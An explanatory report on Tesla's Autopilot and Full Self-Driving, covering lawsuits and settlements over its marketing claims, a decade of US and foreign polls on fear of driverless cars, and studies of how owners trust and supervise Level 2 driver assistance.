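A lawsuit by Californians who bought cars or software from Tesla also depended on what each person had seen. The buyers say Tesla misled them by claiming that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. In 2025 District Judge Rita Lin let thousands of them sue together because they had probably been exposed to the claim on Tesla's website. On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out her order, ruling that the buyers could not show that everyone in the group had seen the claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class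 Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

The judges did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case is still pending. The ruling matters because few people will pay for their own lawsuit over software that cost several thousand dollars. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard.

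Investors have also sued, claiming that Tesla overstated what its driver assistance could do. A federal judge in California dismissed their case in 2024, partly because some of the statements were "puffery", or praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The dismissal does not establish that the statements were true or settle whether they misled drivers. Praise too vague to affect a share price might still make a driver less careful.

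### Settlements and missing verdicts

Jury trials are rare for Tesla because crash lawsuits often end in dismissal or settlement, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2024, just before trial, Tesla settled with the family of the man who died at Mountain View for an undisclosed sum. The trial would have tested a stronger claim about the software than the Key Largo claim, because Autopilot itself had steered the car towards the barrier.

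In September 2026 Tesla settled another case shortly before its jury trial. A 31-year-old man had died in February 2023 when his 2014 Model S hit a fire truck on Interstate 680 in California at 70 mph. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, Autopilot had come on about 12 minutes earlier, and the lawsuit alleged that Tesla's advertising had led the man to believe the car would drive itself. Tesla blamed him for ignoring its warnings. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", which allowed the claim to proceed without deciding whether the name had misled this driver.

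The settlement terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Tesla paid a large sum because it expected to lose or a small one to avoid the cost of a trial. Carscoops thinks Tesla wanted to keep Musk's statements away from a jury, which is plausible after the Miami verdict but unconfirmed.

Settlements also distort the record of verdicts. If Tesla settles the cases it is most likely to lose, its two wins in three trials make its legal position look stronger than it is, though the opposite may be true if judges dismiss many weak claims before trial.

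Evidence can still become public when a case settles. Reporters published the Autopilot director's testimony about the 2016 video more than a year before the Mountain View case settled.

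## What surveys of the general public show

Most people know about Autopilot's crashes only from the news, in less detail than a jury hears. Polls since 2016 show that most Americans are afraid of driverless cars, but this fear has not consistently risen after Tesla's crashes. Trust in driver assistance grew between 2019 and 2025. Tesla itself had become unpopular by 2025, partly because of Elon Musk's politics.

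Polls about "self-driving cars" measure at least four different things:

- fear of driverless cars;
- trust in driver assistance, such as Autopilot and FSD;
- trust in Tesla's technology in particular;
- liking for Tesla as a company.

These can differ within one person. Someone might use lane centring every day, refuse to get into a driverless taxi and dislike Musk.

### Before and after the news of Williston

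The consultancy AlixPartners happened to survey US car owners shortly before and shortly after the Williston death became public on 30 June 2016. Interest in self-driving cars fell by about three percentage points between the two online surveys, according to CIO's *U.S. driver interest in self-driving cars dips slightly after Tesla crash*, which also gives these figures:

| Answer | 30 May–7 June | 12–20 July |
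|---|---|---|
| Named Tesla when asked which self-driving cars they knew of | 23.1% | 55.3% |
| Named Google | 41% | 19.7% |
| Confident they could take back full control at any time | 90% | 86% |
| Confident the maker would guarantee that the car won't cause an accident | 86% | 79% |
| Confident they could text, read or watch a film in self-drive mode | 56% | 48% |

If each survey had about 1,500 respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 3.6 points on a question that divides people evenly, so the fall in interest may not be real. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger drops in the last three rows. The last drop is arguably good news, because nobody should watch a film while using Autopilot, and many people were starting to think of Tesla as a self-driving car.

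The share of respondents who named Google's cars fell by half in six weeks, probably because each person gave only one name and more of them chose Tesla after the crash. Tesla's rise from 23% to 55% therefore probably overstates the growth in awareness of the company. A car with driver assistance had become the public's main example of a self-driving car. Fortune reported that awareness of the technology in general rose by about ten points.

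Boston Consulting Group surveyed more than 1,500 people in the United States, Germany and China that July. According to Fortune, 48% of Americans and 41% of Germans were willing to try a fully self-driving car, slightly fewer than in August 2015. In China the share rose from 75% to 81%. The declines could have happened at any time in those 11 months, so they are weaker evidence of the crash's effect than the AlixPartners surveys.

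### Ten years of fear

AAA, the American motoring association, has the longest series of surveys on fear of fully self-driving vehicles. It asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in one, would trust it, or are unsure.

| Survey | Afraid | News since the survey above |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | About 75% | |
| Early 2017 | 78% | Williston death |
| December 2017 | 63% | NTSB finds that Autopilot's design contributed to the Williston crash |
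| Spring 2018 | 73% | Uber and Mountain View deaths |
| 2019 | 71% | NTSB publishes data on Mountain View |
| January 2020 | About 60% | Delray Beach and Key Largo deaths |
| 2022 | 55% | NHTSA opens its second Autopilot inquiry |
| 2023 | 68% | San Francisco pile-up involving a Tesla |
| January 2024 | 66% | Cruise scandal; Tesla recalls two million cars |
| January 2025 | 61% | NHTSA publishes its findings on 956 crashes |

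Fear barely changed after the Williston crash. Automotive Fleet reported that three in four drivers were afraid in the 2016 survey, and Fortune (2017) put the next year's figure at 78%, which AAA described as unchanged. The figure then fell 15 points in the year the NTSB criticised Autopilot's design.

The rise in fear of self-driving cars in 2018 is the clearest sign that crashes can affect public trust. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian that March, and the Mountain View Tesla driver died a few days later. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) reports that fear rose from 63% to 73% overall, and from 49% to 64% among millennials. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, singles out the Uber crash, while Fox Business' *Drivers quickly losing trust in self-driving cars after incidents* names both Uber and Tesla. AAA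 polled after both deaths, so its figures can't separate their effects. The Uber crash seems more likely to be the main cause because that car was a prototype of the technology AAA asked about, and the person it killed was a bystander.

AAA's figures for trust and fear from before and after about 2019 may not be comparable. In 2018, 7% of drivers were unsure and 20% would trust a self-driving car. In January 2020, 28% didn't know how they felt and 12% would trust one, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Reluctance Still High Regarding Self-Driving Vehicles*. The figure of about 60% afraid comes from subtracting those two groups. Trust and fear both fell as the share of unsure drivers grew, perhaps because AAA changed how it offered that answer.

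AASHTO Journal also reported the next big jump in fear in AAA's surveys, from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023. Autoblog (2024) suggests that one cause was a pile-up in San Francisco over Thanksgiving 2022, which a Tesla driver blamed on FSD. The timing fits, but AAA's figures don't show whether the people who became afraid had heard of the crash.

The following year's result fits less well with the idea that bad news makes people more afraid. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged an injured pedestrian 20 feet, and California's DMV determined that Cruise had withheld evidence about it. Two months later Tesla recalled two million cars. Yet Carey's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* reports that 66% of the 1,010 drivers AAA polled in January 2024 were afraid, slightly fewer than the year before. Perhaps the people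 most easily alarmed were already afraid by then.

AAA's January 2025 figure, apparently its newest, was 61%, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports a sample of 888 drivers and a margin of error of 4.4 points. The margin of error for the change between the two years is about six points, so the five-point fall could be due to chance.

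### Newer polls, and a look abroad

Unease about driverless cars was still widespread in 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one, while 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable (*Most U.S. adults say they would be uncomfortable riding*, 2026). Only 5% had ever ridden in one, so nearly everyone was judging from other people's accounts.

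JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) combines seven measures of comfort with driverless cars into a 100-point index. The April 2026 survey covered 2,898 vehicle owners. The index rose from 37 in 2023 to 39 in 2024 and was also 39 in 2026, even though the share of owners who could correctly identify full automation had risen from 43% to 58% since 2024.

YouGov found that Americans had become slightly more enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), a September survey of 1,164 people, 25% were very or somewhat enthusiastic. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 people, 32% were. The increase is slightly larger than chance would easily explain. In the May survey, though, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in, and only 7% thought a driverless car was.

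People worry about job losses as well as crashes, and even a perfect safety record would not remove the concern about jobs. When YouGov asked about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59% picked job losses for human drivers, the same share as picked technical malfunctions. KPBS (2026) reported that a University of California San Diego analysis of 4,631 people's answers to a Pew survey found that about 85% expected driverless cars to cost jobs.

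People in other countries are also wary of driverless cars. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about them. YouGov also found that 79% of 1,000 British adults had little or no trust in driverless taxis, compared with 74% of 1,002 American adults in August 2025. Distrust is therefore at least as high in Britain as in the United States, where the best-known Autopilot crashes happened.

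### Driver assistance gained trust

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on a yearly survey designed to represent the US population. Over those six years, drivers came to prefer Level 2 systems, the kind Tesla sells to the public. They also came to trust these systems more and see them as safer, but they became less comfortable with driverless taxis and privately owned driverless cars.

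Trust in Level 2 systems rose during the years of NHTSA's second Autopilot inquiry and the two-million-car recall. This suggests that Tesla's troubles did not make Americans reject driver assistance as a whole, though they may have slowed the increase, or reduced trust in Tesla while trust in other carmakers' systems grew. The foundation also surveyed only licensed drivers who knew at least a little about vehicle automation. That group changes as more people buy cars with these features, so part of the increase may come from a change in who was surveyed.

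Many people don't know which kind of system is on sale. In AAA's 2023 survey, 22% of Americans expected systems with names such as Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car without any supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. A year later, four in ten drivers either thought they could buy a car that drives itself while they sleep or weren't sure, Carey reported. AAA asked about the three names together, so its survey can't show whether "Autopilot" misleads people more than the others.

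In a 2022 survey by the insurance marketplace Policygenius, 33% of respondents said that even a car with "full self-driving capability" would need the driver's constant attention. That was the correct answer for a Tesla with the package of that name, and two-thirds of respondents did not give it, though some of them may have been thinking of a future car that drives itself. Insurance Journal nevertheless presented the result as a sign of public scepticism.

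The same person may therefore make both mistakes, being too afraid to ride in a driverless taxi but expecting far too much of Autopilot in a borrowed Tesla.

### Tesla's lead over its rivals

For several years, Americans trusted Tesla more than any other company with self-driving technology, despite its crashes. In March and April 2018, after the Uber and Mountain View deaths, the car-shopping site Autolist asked 1,326 consumers which companies they trusted most to bring a self-driving car to market. Morris reports in *The Most Trusted Company For Self-Driving Tech* that Tesla came first with 32%, ahead of Toyota with 15%, but warns that Tesla may have won "by default" as the most familiar name. Waymo, a leader in the field, got less than 1%, probably because few people recognised it and the survey did not mention its link to Google.

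A year later Tesla was still first, but with 24%. InsideEVs' *Tesla Ranks Tops In Autonomous Driving Survey* reports that Autolist's analyst thought several high-profile crashes and concerns about driver monitoring "may be eroding" Tesla's reputation. General Motors rose from 9% to 15% and Toyota from 15% to 18%, while the share who trusted no company fell from 27% to 22%. Because people could choose only one company, Tesla may have lost votes to rivals that had become more attractive, even if nobody trusted Tesla less.

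Teslarati, a news site friendly to Tesla, reported that Tesla also ranked first in a later survey, from about 2022, with Toyota second at 19%. Such rankings don't show whether people think even the leader is safe.

### One point or 62%

Two later polls tried to measure the effect of bad news about Tesla more directly and got very different answers.

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed Americans around the start of September 2021, weeks after NHTSA opened its second Autopilot inquiry. It asked whether they trusted autonomous vehicles, told them about the Tesla crashes and the investigation, and asked again. Ohio State University's *Nearly Half the Public Thinks Autonomous Vehicles Are Less Safe* reports that the share who trusted the vehicles rose by one point, within the poll's two-point margin of error, and the share who lacked trust stayed the same.

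In January 2024, Forbes Advisor and the polling firm OnePoll surveyed 2,000 Americans, and 62% said Tesla's recalls had made them lose confidence in its automation technology (Gilboy, 2024, *Most Americans Wary of Self-Driving Cars as Trust in Tesla Wanes*).

Morning Consult measured trust twice and compared the levels, while Forbes asked people whether their own opinion had changed for a particular reason. Someone who never trusted Tesla might say yes to express disapproval, and others may misremember what they used to think. Only 45% of people in the Forbes survey distrusted self-driving technology in general, so many of the 62% who said yes either distrusted only Tesla or had lost some confidence without becoming distrustful.

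In AAA's survey that month, fear of self-driving cars was two points lower than in 2023, which suggests that the recall did not cause a general collapse of confidence. AAA did not ask about Tesla, however, so the 62% may still have been right about themselves.

Morning Consult's method, by contrast, may hide a real effect. People like to be consistent, so they may repeat an answer they gave a few minutes earlier. A short description also has much less effect than weeks of news with photographs of a wrecked car, and anyone who already knew about the crashes learned nothing new from it. The news was about Tesla, but the question was about autonomous vehicles in general.

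Morning Consult's earlier polls add little. *Forty Percent Of Voters Think Autonomous Cars Are as Safe or Safer* (Graham, 2017) reports that in 2017, 22% of registered voters thought self-driving cars were safer than human drivers and 35% thought they were less safe. In 2021, 22% of adults said safer and nearly half said less safe. The share who answered "as safe" fell from 18% in 2017 to 8% in 2018, then rose to 17% in 2021. Opinion is unlikely to swing like that, so the wording or the samples probably differed.

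Comparisons between pollsters are even riskier. The think tank Brookings found that 20% of people viewed self-driving cars favourably, and described this as a drop from 32% in a Morning Consult poll of spring 2018. The unfavourable shares were nearly the same, at 59% and 57%. Most of the apparent drop therefore corresponds to a larger share of people expressing no opinion either way, and that share can depend on how a survey offers the choice.

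### Comments and tweets

Researchers have also tracked public opinion through social media posts, which appear daily and can show reactions that a yearly poll would miss. *YouTube AV 50K* (2018) is a collection of comments on YouTube videos about autonomous vehicles. Google's language software scored each comment from −1 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). The scores peaked in February 2018, fell sharply in March after a fatal crash, and had recovered by about the middle of the year.

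The Uber and Mountain View deaths both happened in March 2018, so their effects can't be separated using monthly scores. The recovery in scores is also hard to interpret. AAA still found 71% of drivers afraid in 2019, which suggests that the mix of commenters had changed more than public opinion had. A shocking video attracts people who would never comment on a product review, and when they leave, the average score rises again even if nobody has changed their mind.

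*Investigating The Impacting Factors on The Public's Attitudes Towards Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) applied a similar method to Twitter. It found that 65% of tweets mentioning Tesla were positive and attributed this to Tesla's contribution to developing the technology. But Tesla has unusually devoted fans, and many of its shareholders also post about it. Sentiment software measures tone, which is a poor guide to trust. It may classify "Thank God the driver survived" as positive and a calm request for better driver monitoring as negative.

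Neither study isolates the reaction to an Autopilot crash. Doing so would require following the same accounts before and after a crash and comparing them with accounts that discussed other carmakers.

### Musk's politics as a rival explanation

The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report (EVIR), a series of US consumer surveys, found in mid-2025 that 26% of respondents viewed Tesla positively and 39% negatively. The gap had grown from seven points in April to 13, according to Gizmodo's *Tesla Is the Least Trusted EV in the U.S., Survey Finds*. Tesla also had the lowest safety rating of any major electric car maker, with 55% of respondents considering its cars safe.

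A larger EVIR survey, published in August, polled more than 8,000 people. After reading a description of FSD, 48% said it should be illegal and 35% said it should be legal, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Is Deeply Unpopular, Survey Shows* (2025). 66% would hold Tesla responsible for accidents involving its driver assistance. That figure isn't comparable with the 33% of blame that the Miami jury gave Tesla, because the jurors had to divide responsibility between the company and the driver.

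CleanTechnica suggests that the Miami trial affected these opinions. That is doubtful, because Gizmodo reported that 55% already wanted FSD banned in the earlier survey, seven points more than in August. The apparent drop in support for a ban is also uncertain, because the two surveys may have described FSD differently.

Tesla was also in the news for Musk's politics. He backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election and worked in Trump's administration in early 2025. In January 2026 EVIR asked people considering an electric car about Musk's renewed donations to the Republican Party. The news made 41% of them less favourable towards Tesla, according to Electric & Hybrid Vehicle Technology International's *Toyota and Honda dominate US consumer trust in EV brands*. The share was 63% among Democrats and 31% among independents. Crashes do not easily explain a gap that wide, since both groups could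 read the same news about them.

Fear of the technology varies much less by party. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 67% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 69% of Republicans were very or somewhat worried about driverless cars. If anger at Musk were causing that worry, Democrats should have been clearly more worried than Republicans.

The timing of Tesla's decline is less helpful. Auto Service World noted that Tesla's scores kept falling in 2025 even as Musk tried to step back from politics. But he was also talking about founding a new party that summer, and people don't stop resenting something as soon as it ends. Tesla's driverless taxis also had an awkward launch in Austin at about the same time. The fall in Autolist's ranking between 2018 and 2019 came years before Musk supported Trump, so it can't be a reaction to that.

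EVIR's questions about buying a Tesla show why it is so difficult to divide the blame:

| Reason the survey mentioned | Less likely to buy a Tesla |
|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving (August 2025) | 35% |
| Musk's political donations (January 2026) | 39% |
| Missed promises about autonomous driving (January 2026) | 32% |

For each reason the survey mentioned, about a third of people or slightly more said it put them off. Someone who had already decided never to buy a Tesla could give that answer every time, just as people who never trusted Tesla could tell Forbes that the recalls had made them lose confidence in the company. The percentages therefore can't be added up or used to rank the causes. The figure for donations also covers only people considering an electric car.

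Musk's politics probably explain a good part of the recent dislike of Tesla, especially among Democrats, but little of the fear of driverless cars. Surveys could test this better by tracking Republicans' opinion of Tesla's technology separately. If their trust fell after a crash or a recall, Musk's support for their party would be an unlikely reason.

### Separating a crash from the company's response

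None of these surveys isolates the effect of Tesla's conduct. AlixPartners came closest to measuring the effect of a crash becoming public, but by mid-July 2016 the news also included Tesla's claim that Autopilot was safer than manual driving and the accusation that the company had sold shares without disclosing the death. The drop in confidence could be a reaction to any of these. The effect of a recall is also hard to isolate, because people who hear of one learn about a defect, a regulator's pressure and a company's repair all at once.

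EVIR's question about missed promises comes closest to addressing Tesla's conduct. After hearing that Tesla had not carried out plans it announced in 2025, 36% said they were less confident in the company. But failing to carry out plans is different from how Tesla handles a fatal crash, and EVIR asked respondents to judge for themselves how their confidence had changed.

Kim, Kelley-Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Users’ Understanding of Automated Vehicles and Perception to Improve Traffic Safety*, surveyed 3,349 Americans and then interviewed 93 of them about their answers. People explained their distrust by pointing to unfamiliar technology, possible glitches, too little testing and hazards the car might not detect. This is some evidence that a company's conduct is not what people think of first. A company's silence or its attacks on a dead driver might still affect trust indirectly, for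 instance by making people doubt its safety figures. To detect that, researchers would have to describe the same crash to randomly chosen groups and vary only the company's response.

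## What owners believe and how they behave at the wheel

Owners who have taken part in studies mostly trust Autopilot, which they know from daily driving rather than from the news. Their trust has tended to grow with use, even after the car did something alarming. In-car cameras have recorded drivers looking away from the road for longer with Autopilot on, although one large study found that drivers still reacted in time when the system ran into difficulty. These findings cover software from roughly 2016 to 2022, before Tesla made the cabin camera its main way of monitoring drivers.

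### Trust that survived surprises

In April and May 2016, shortly before the Williston death became public, 162 Tesla owners took an online survey about Autopilot and about Summon, a feature that parks the car while the driver stands outside. *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dikmen and Burns, 2017) reports that owners whose cars had behaved unexpectedly trusted them less than other owners did, but that trust rose over time in both groups.

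Dikmen (2017), in *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles*, a thesis based on the same survey, reports that 68 of the 109 Autopilot users had experienced at least one surprise. About three-quarters of the 91 incidents they described involved lane detection. Cars swerved, tried to follow an exit ramp or headed for another lane for no apparent reason, sometimes one with oncoming traffic. Most of the other incidents involved sudden braking or uncomfortable changes of speed.

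Drivers rated the risk of these incidents at only 2.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Autopilot users as a whole rated their trust at 2.8 when they first used the system and 4.0 at the time of the survey. Nearly all drivers who had an incident took over, and most switched Autopilot back on afterward. None of the incidents ended badly, so drivers could easily have remembered them as proof that failures are manageable, which is true only of failures they notice in time.

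The rise in trust may be smaller than it looks, because owners had to remember how they felt when Autopilot was new. Someone who has come to like the system may exaggerate their early doubts. Memory could also explain why drivers who had an incident reported lower initial trust. Dikmen thinks it more likely that these drivers really were more sceptical, and therefore noticed more errors or tested the system harder.

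The survey recruited owners through forums and social media. Of the respondents, 94% were men and 94% rated their computer skills as above average or expert. Owners who had tried Autopilot and stopped using it had little reason to answer, which would also raise the average.

### What regular users admit to

In 2021, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit research body, surveyed a broader group of 604 owners who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*). General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads and uses a camera to monitor their eyes. Tesla's Autopilot and the surveyed version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

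| Answer | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| Text at least sometimes with the system on (off) | 49% (14%) | 19% (10%) | 44% (18%) |
| Look away for more than a few seconds with it on (off) | 54% (12%) | 22% (10%) | 44% (19%) |
| Watch videos with it on (off) | 5% (4%) | 9% (4%) | 20% (8%) |
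| Consider texting safe with it on (off) | 60% (2%) | 14% (2%) | 32% (3%) |
| Have had to step in suddenly after unexpected behaviour | 25% | 23% | 48% |

The first row is the clearest sign of overreliance. Among the Autopilot users who were comfortable not watching, 43% were comfortable doing so on low-speed local roads, although Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways. That group was about 18% of all the Autopilot users in the survey.

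Super Cruise users were even more willing than Autopilot users to let the car drive itself, so overreliance was not unique to Tesla. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) suggested that design and marketing had contributed. Advertisements for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song, and "ProPILOT Assist" sounds more like help for a driver than "Autopilot" does. But Autopilot users were also younger than the other groups, and both they and Super Cruise users were mostly men. Because the owners chose their own cars, the survey can't separate the effects of design and marketing from those of differences between the owners.

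The groups also answered in different ways. Two-thirds of the Autopilot users replied online, compared with a tenth of the Super Cruise users, who mostly spoke to an interviewer by phone. People may hide bad habits from an interviewer, and online respondents may click through carelessly. Some answers do look careless. One in ten Autopilot users said they at least sometimes slept with the system on, but 6% also said they slept at the wheel with it off, which is hard to believe. Figures for rare behaviour, such as sleeping or reading a book, are therefore unreliable.

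Reported texting was 18% with Autopilot off and 44% with it on, a difference that careless answers can't easily explain. The kind of road could explain part of it, since people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where they might feel freer to pick up a phone even without it.

Of the Autopilot users, 84% had received a reminder to pay attention, and 57% thought such reminders were extremely helpful for getting drivers to do so. Among Autopilot users who had been doing something else when a reminder came, 36% said they now did that activity less often, and 19% said they did it more often. Some of the 19% may have decided they could rely on the car to alert them when they were too distracted.

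### Relaxed on Autopilot, tense on FSD Beta

Interviews can reveal how drivers justify this behaviour to themselves. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* between February and June 2022. The interviews averaged 78 minutes. Of the drivers, 82% had both Autopilot and FSD Beta, and the rest had only Autopilot.

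Seventy-three drivers said Autopilot reduced their mental or physical effort, while 25 said FSD Beta increased it. One driver took over from FSD Beta 43 times on an 11-mile round trip, and others compared supervising it to babysitting. Another estimated that Autopilot needed about 80% of normal attention and FSD Beta 200%. Drivers said they gripped the wheel more firmly with FSD Beta and kept a foot near the pedals.

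Forty-six people described failing to monitor the road or taking their eyes off it while using Autopilot, and 15 described daydreaming or nodding off. One said, "I have gone 44 miles without looking up on Autopilot." Another answered emails on familiar roads, looking away for 15 to 20 seconds at a time. A third hit a block of Styrofoam that neither he nor the car had detected. Drivers often defended such habits by citing years of experience with the system or a straight, empty road.

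Nearly half of the drivers (48) had used Autopilot on roads or in conditions it wasn't designed for. Some hadn't known about the limits, and others were curious or had found that it seemed to work there. Some owners in both the interviews and the IIHS survey admitted defeating the steering-wheel check.

Some drivers also reported benefits from using Autopilot. Forty-seven said they felt more aware of the traffic around them because they no longer had to concentrate on staying in the lane, and 15 said they drove less aggressively. The 47 may have been more aware, but drivers are poor judges of what they failed to see. Nordhoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which drivers reported multitasking about as much with automation as without it.

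The counts show how many people raised a subject when asked fairly open questions, so they do not estimate how common each behaviour is among owners. Tesla enthusiasts were also probably overrepresented, since Nordhoff and colleagues recruited through Tesla forums and social media, and Tesla had given many of the FSD testers early access because of their high safety scores. Such volunteers might be expected to defend the car, which makes their admissions more credible.

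Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched 99 of the interviews for passages in which drivers linked a manoeuvre to safety or trust. In 26 passages, the driver felt safe about the car's braking, though in seven of those the car had not braked as the driver wanted. Drivers explained that they still felt safe because they could quickly override it. Another driver was impressed when Autopilot moved into a lane that looked no faster but turned out to be faster. An odd manoeuvre can increase trust if the driver decides that it was the better choice. Drivers lost trust when the car failed to do what they expected in a situation they considered dangerous.

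### Two MIT studies with different answers

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have put cameras and other recorders in cars to observe drivers on ordinary trips. This avoids dishonest or mistaken answers, though people may behave better when they know they are on camera.

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Fridman and colleagues studied drivers who used Autopilot for 34.8% of their miles. The researchers examined 18,928 times Autopilot was switched off and identified 8,729 "tricky situations", in which the car faced some difficulty. They judged whether the driver had anticipated the difficulty or responded in time. They concluded that drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning they noticed and handled what mattered, whether or not they watched the road constantly.

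In *MIT Study*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, Rei breaks down a slightly lower total of 8,682 situations. Drivers acted before the difficulty arose in 90.6% of them and responded promptly in another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% fell under "other", and there were no slow responses or missed hazards.

That is an impressive record, but serious failures could still be common across a large fleet. The cars covered 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them on Autopilot. With no failures observed over that distance, the highest rate compatible with the data at the 95% level is about three failures per 112,500 miles, or one missed hazard every 37,500 miles, provided that failures occur independently. At that rate, a billion miles would produce nearly 27,000 missed hazards, though most might do no harm.

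A bigger limitation is that Fridman and colleagues looked only at occasions when Autopilot disengaged, which usually means that the driver had already reacted to something. If a driver was reading a message when a lorry cut in and the car handled it, Autopilot stayed on and the lapse was not in the sample. The study therefore provides good evidence that drivers who take over usually do so in time, but weaker evidence about how closely they watch the road between takeovers.

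Another MIT group, Morando, Gershon and colleagues, studied the moments when drivers choose to switch Autopilot off in *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (2020). Their follow-up, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), analysed where drivers looked around 290 non-emergency disengagements on highways. Glances away from the road lasted longer with Autopilot on than after drivers had taken over. The most frequent and longest were downwards or towards the centre of the dashboard, and 22% of those exceeded two seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 205 feet.

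Daily Quiddity's *important issue with teslas autopilot* (2021), a blog post about the study, puts the corresponding share in manual driving at 4%. It also reports that drivers looked at their mirrors and side windows more when driving manually. Those glances also leave the road ahead, but they help the driver keep track of traffic. Drivers on Autopilot therefore looked away less often to check traffic and more often for no useful purpose.

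The timing may exaggerate the contrast, because people often take over to change lanes or leave the highway, when they would check their mirrors anyway. A comparison with long stretches of uneventful manual driving might have shown a smaller difference. But drivers who are about to take over may already be paying more attention than they were ten minutes earlier, so their behaviour in the middle of a trip could be worse.

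Both results can be right. A driver can look down for three seconds on an empty highway, look up well before the next junction and take over smoothly. Fridman and colleagues would count that as vigilance, while Morando and colleagues would record a long glance away. Such a driver is safe as long as hazards appear only in predictable places, but one could appear during those three seconds. A study with no crashes and only 112,500 Autopilot miles is too small to measure how often that happens.

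### Learning how long the car will wait

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examined how beginners' habits develop, which neither MIT study shows. It followed 14 people who had never used Level 2 automation. After an hour and a half of training, each drove a 2020 Model 3 as their own car for a month. The cars ran Tesla software from 2021 and 2022, which monitored attention only through the steering wheel.

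Tesla's reminders began silently, with a message and a flashing blue light on the central screen for up to about 15 seconds. If the driver did not respond, the car added tones and finally locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, roughly one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent stage. The two kinds of reminder changed in opposite directions over the month:

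| Estimated rate per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the silent stage | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Drivers became less attentive around the silent reminders, although judging by the escalated reminders alone, they would seem to have become more careful. Between the first and last weeks, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points around the silent reminders. The shares of time spent looking away from the road and the screen and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by nine points. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. They had learned how long the car let them be inattentive and what response it required.

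The reminders were a crude measure of whether drivers were paying attention. In about half of the silent reminders with clear enough video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel that the sensor had not registered. The message also drew drivers' eyes to the central screen, where it appeared. They looked at the road 77% of the time just before a silent reminder and 56% during it.

The final stage, the lockout, seems to have worked better. Four drivers were locked out 16 times, only once in the last week. But one driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts, so the decline mostly reflects how that one person learned. The strictest safeguard may matter most for a few drivers like this one, whose behavior would be hidden in an average.

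Mueller and colleagues analysed only the seconds around reminders, so they can't say how attention changed over whole trips. Sunglasses and darkness often hid the drivers' eyes. The drivers were new to the car as well as to Autopilot, so some of the change may have come from getting used to the car's controls. They also had only a month with the system, while some of Nordhoff's drivers had used it for years.

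Some Volvo drivers also became less attentive over time. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues observed 29 people who each drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist for four weeks between 2016 and 2019. In two of the three groups, drivers were more likely to handle a phone or other object, or take both hands off the wheel, in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group did these things often from the start.

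That third group had newer software, but its training also emphasised the benefits of Pilot Assist, whereas the first two groups had heard more about its limits. Each group had only nine or ten people, so it is impossible to tell whether the software, the training or the mix of drivers made the difference. The study is good evidence that the problem extends beyond Tesla, and a reason to test the effect of training properly.

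### How the safeguards compare

In 2024 IIHS began rating the safeguards. For the reminder test, a driver looked away from the road and held a foam block in both hands. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, the car should give at least two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual warning, within 10 seconds. It should add a third kind or start slowing down before the 20-second mark.

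Lexus's Teammate, two Ford systems and Super Cruise met all the requirements for reminders. Teammate gave audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Tesla's FSD and two versions of ProPILOT Assist did almost as well. These reminders were a clear improvement on those in the Teslas that Mueller and colleagues had studied, where the silent stage alone could last 15 seconds.

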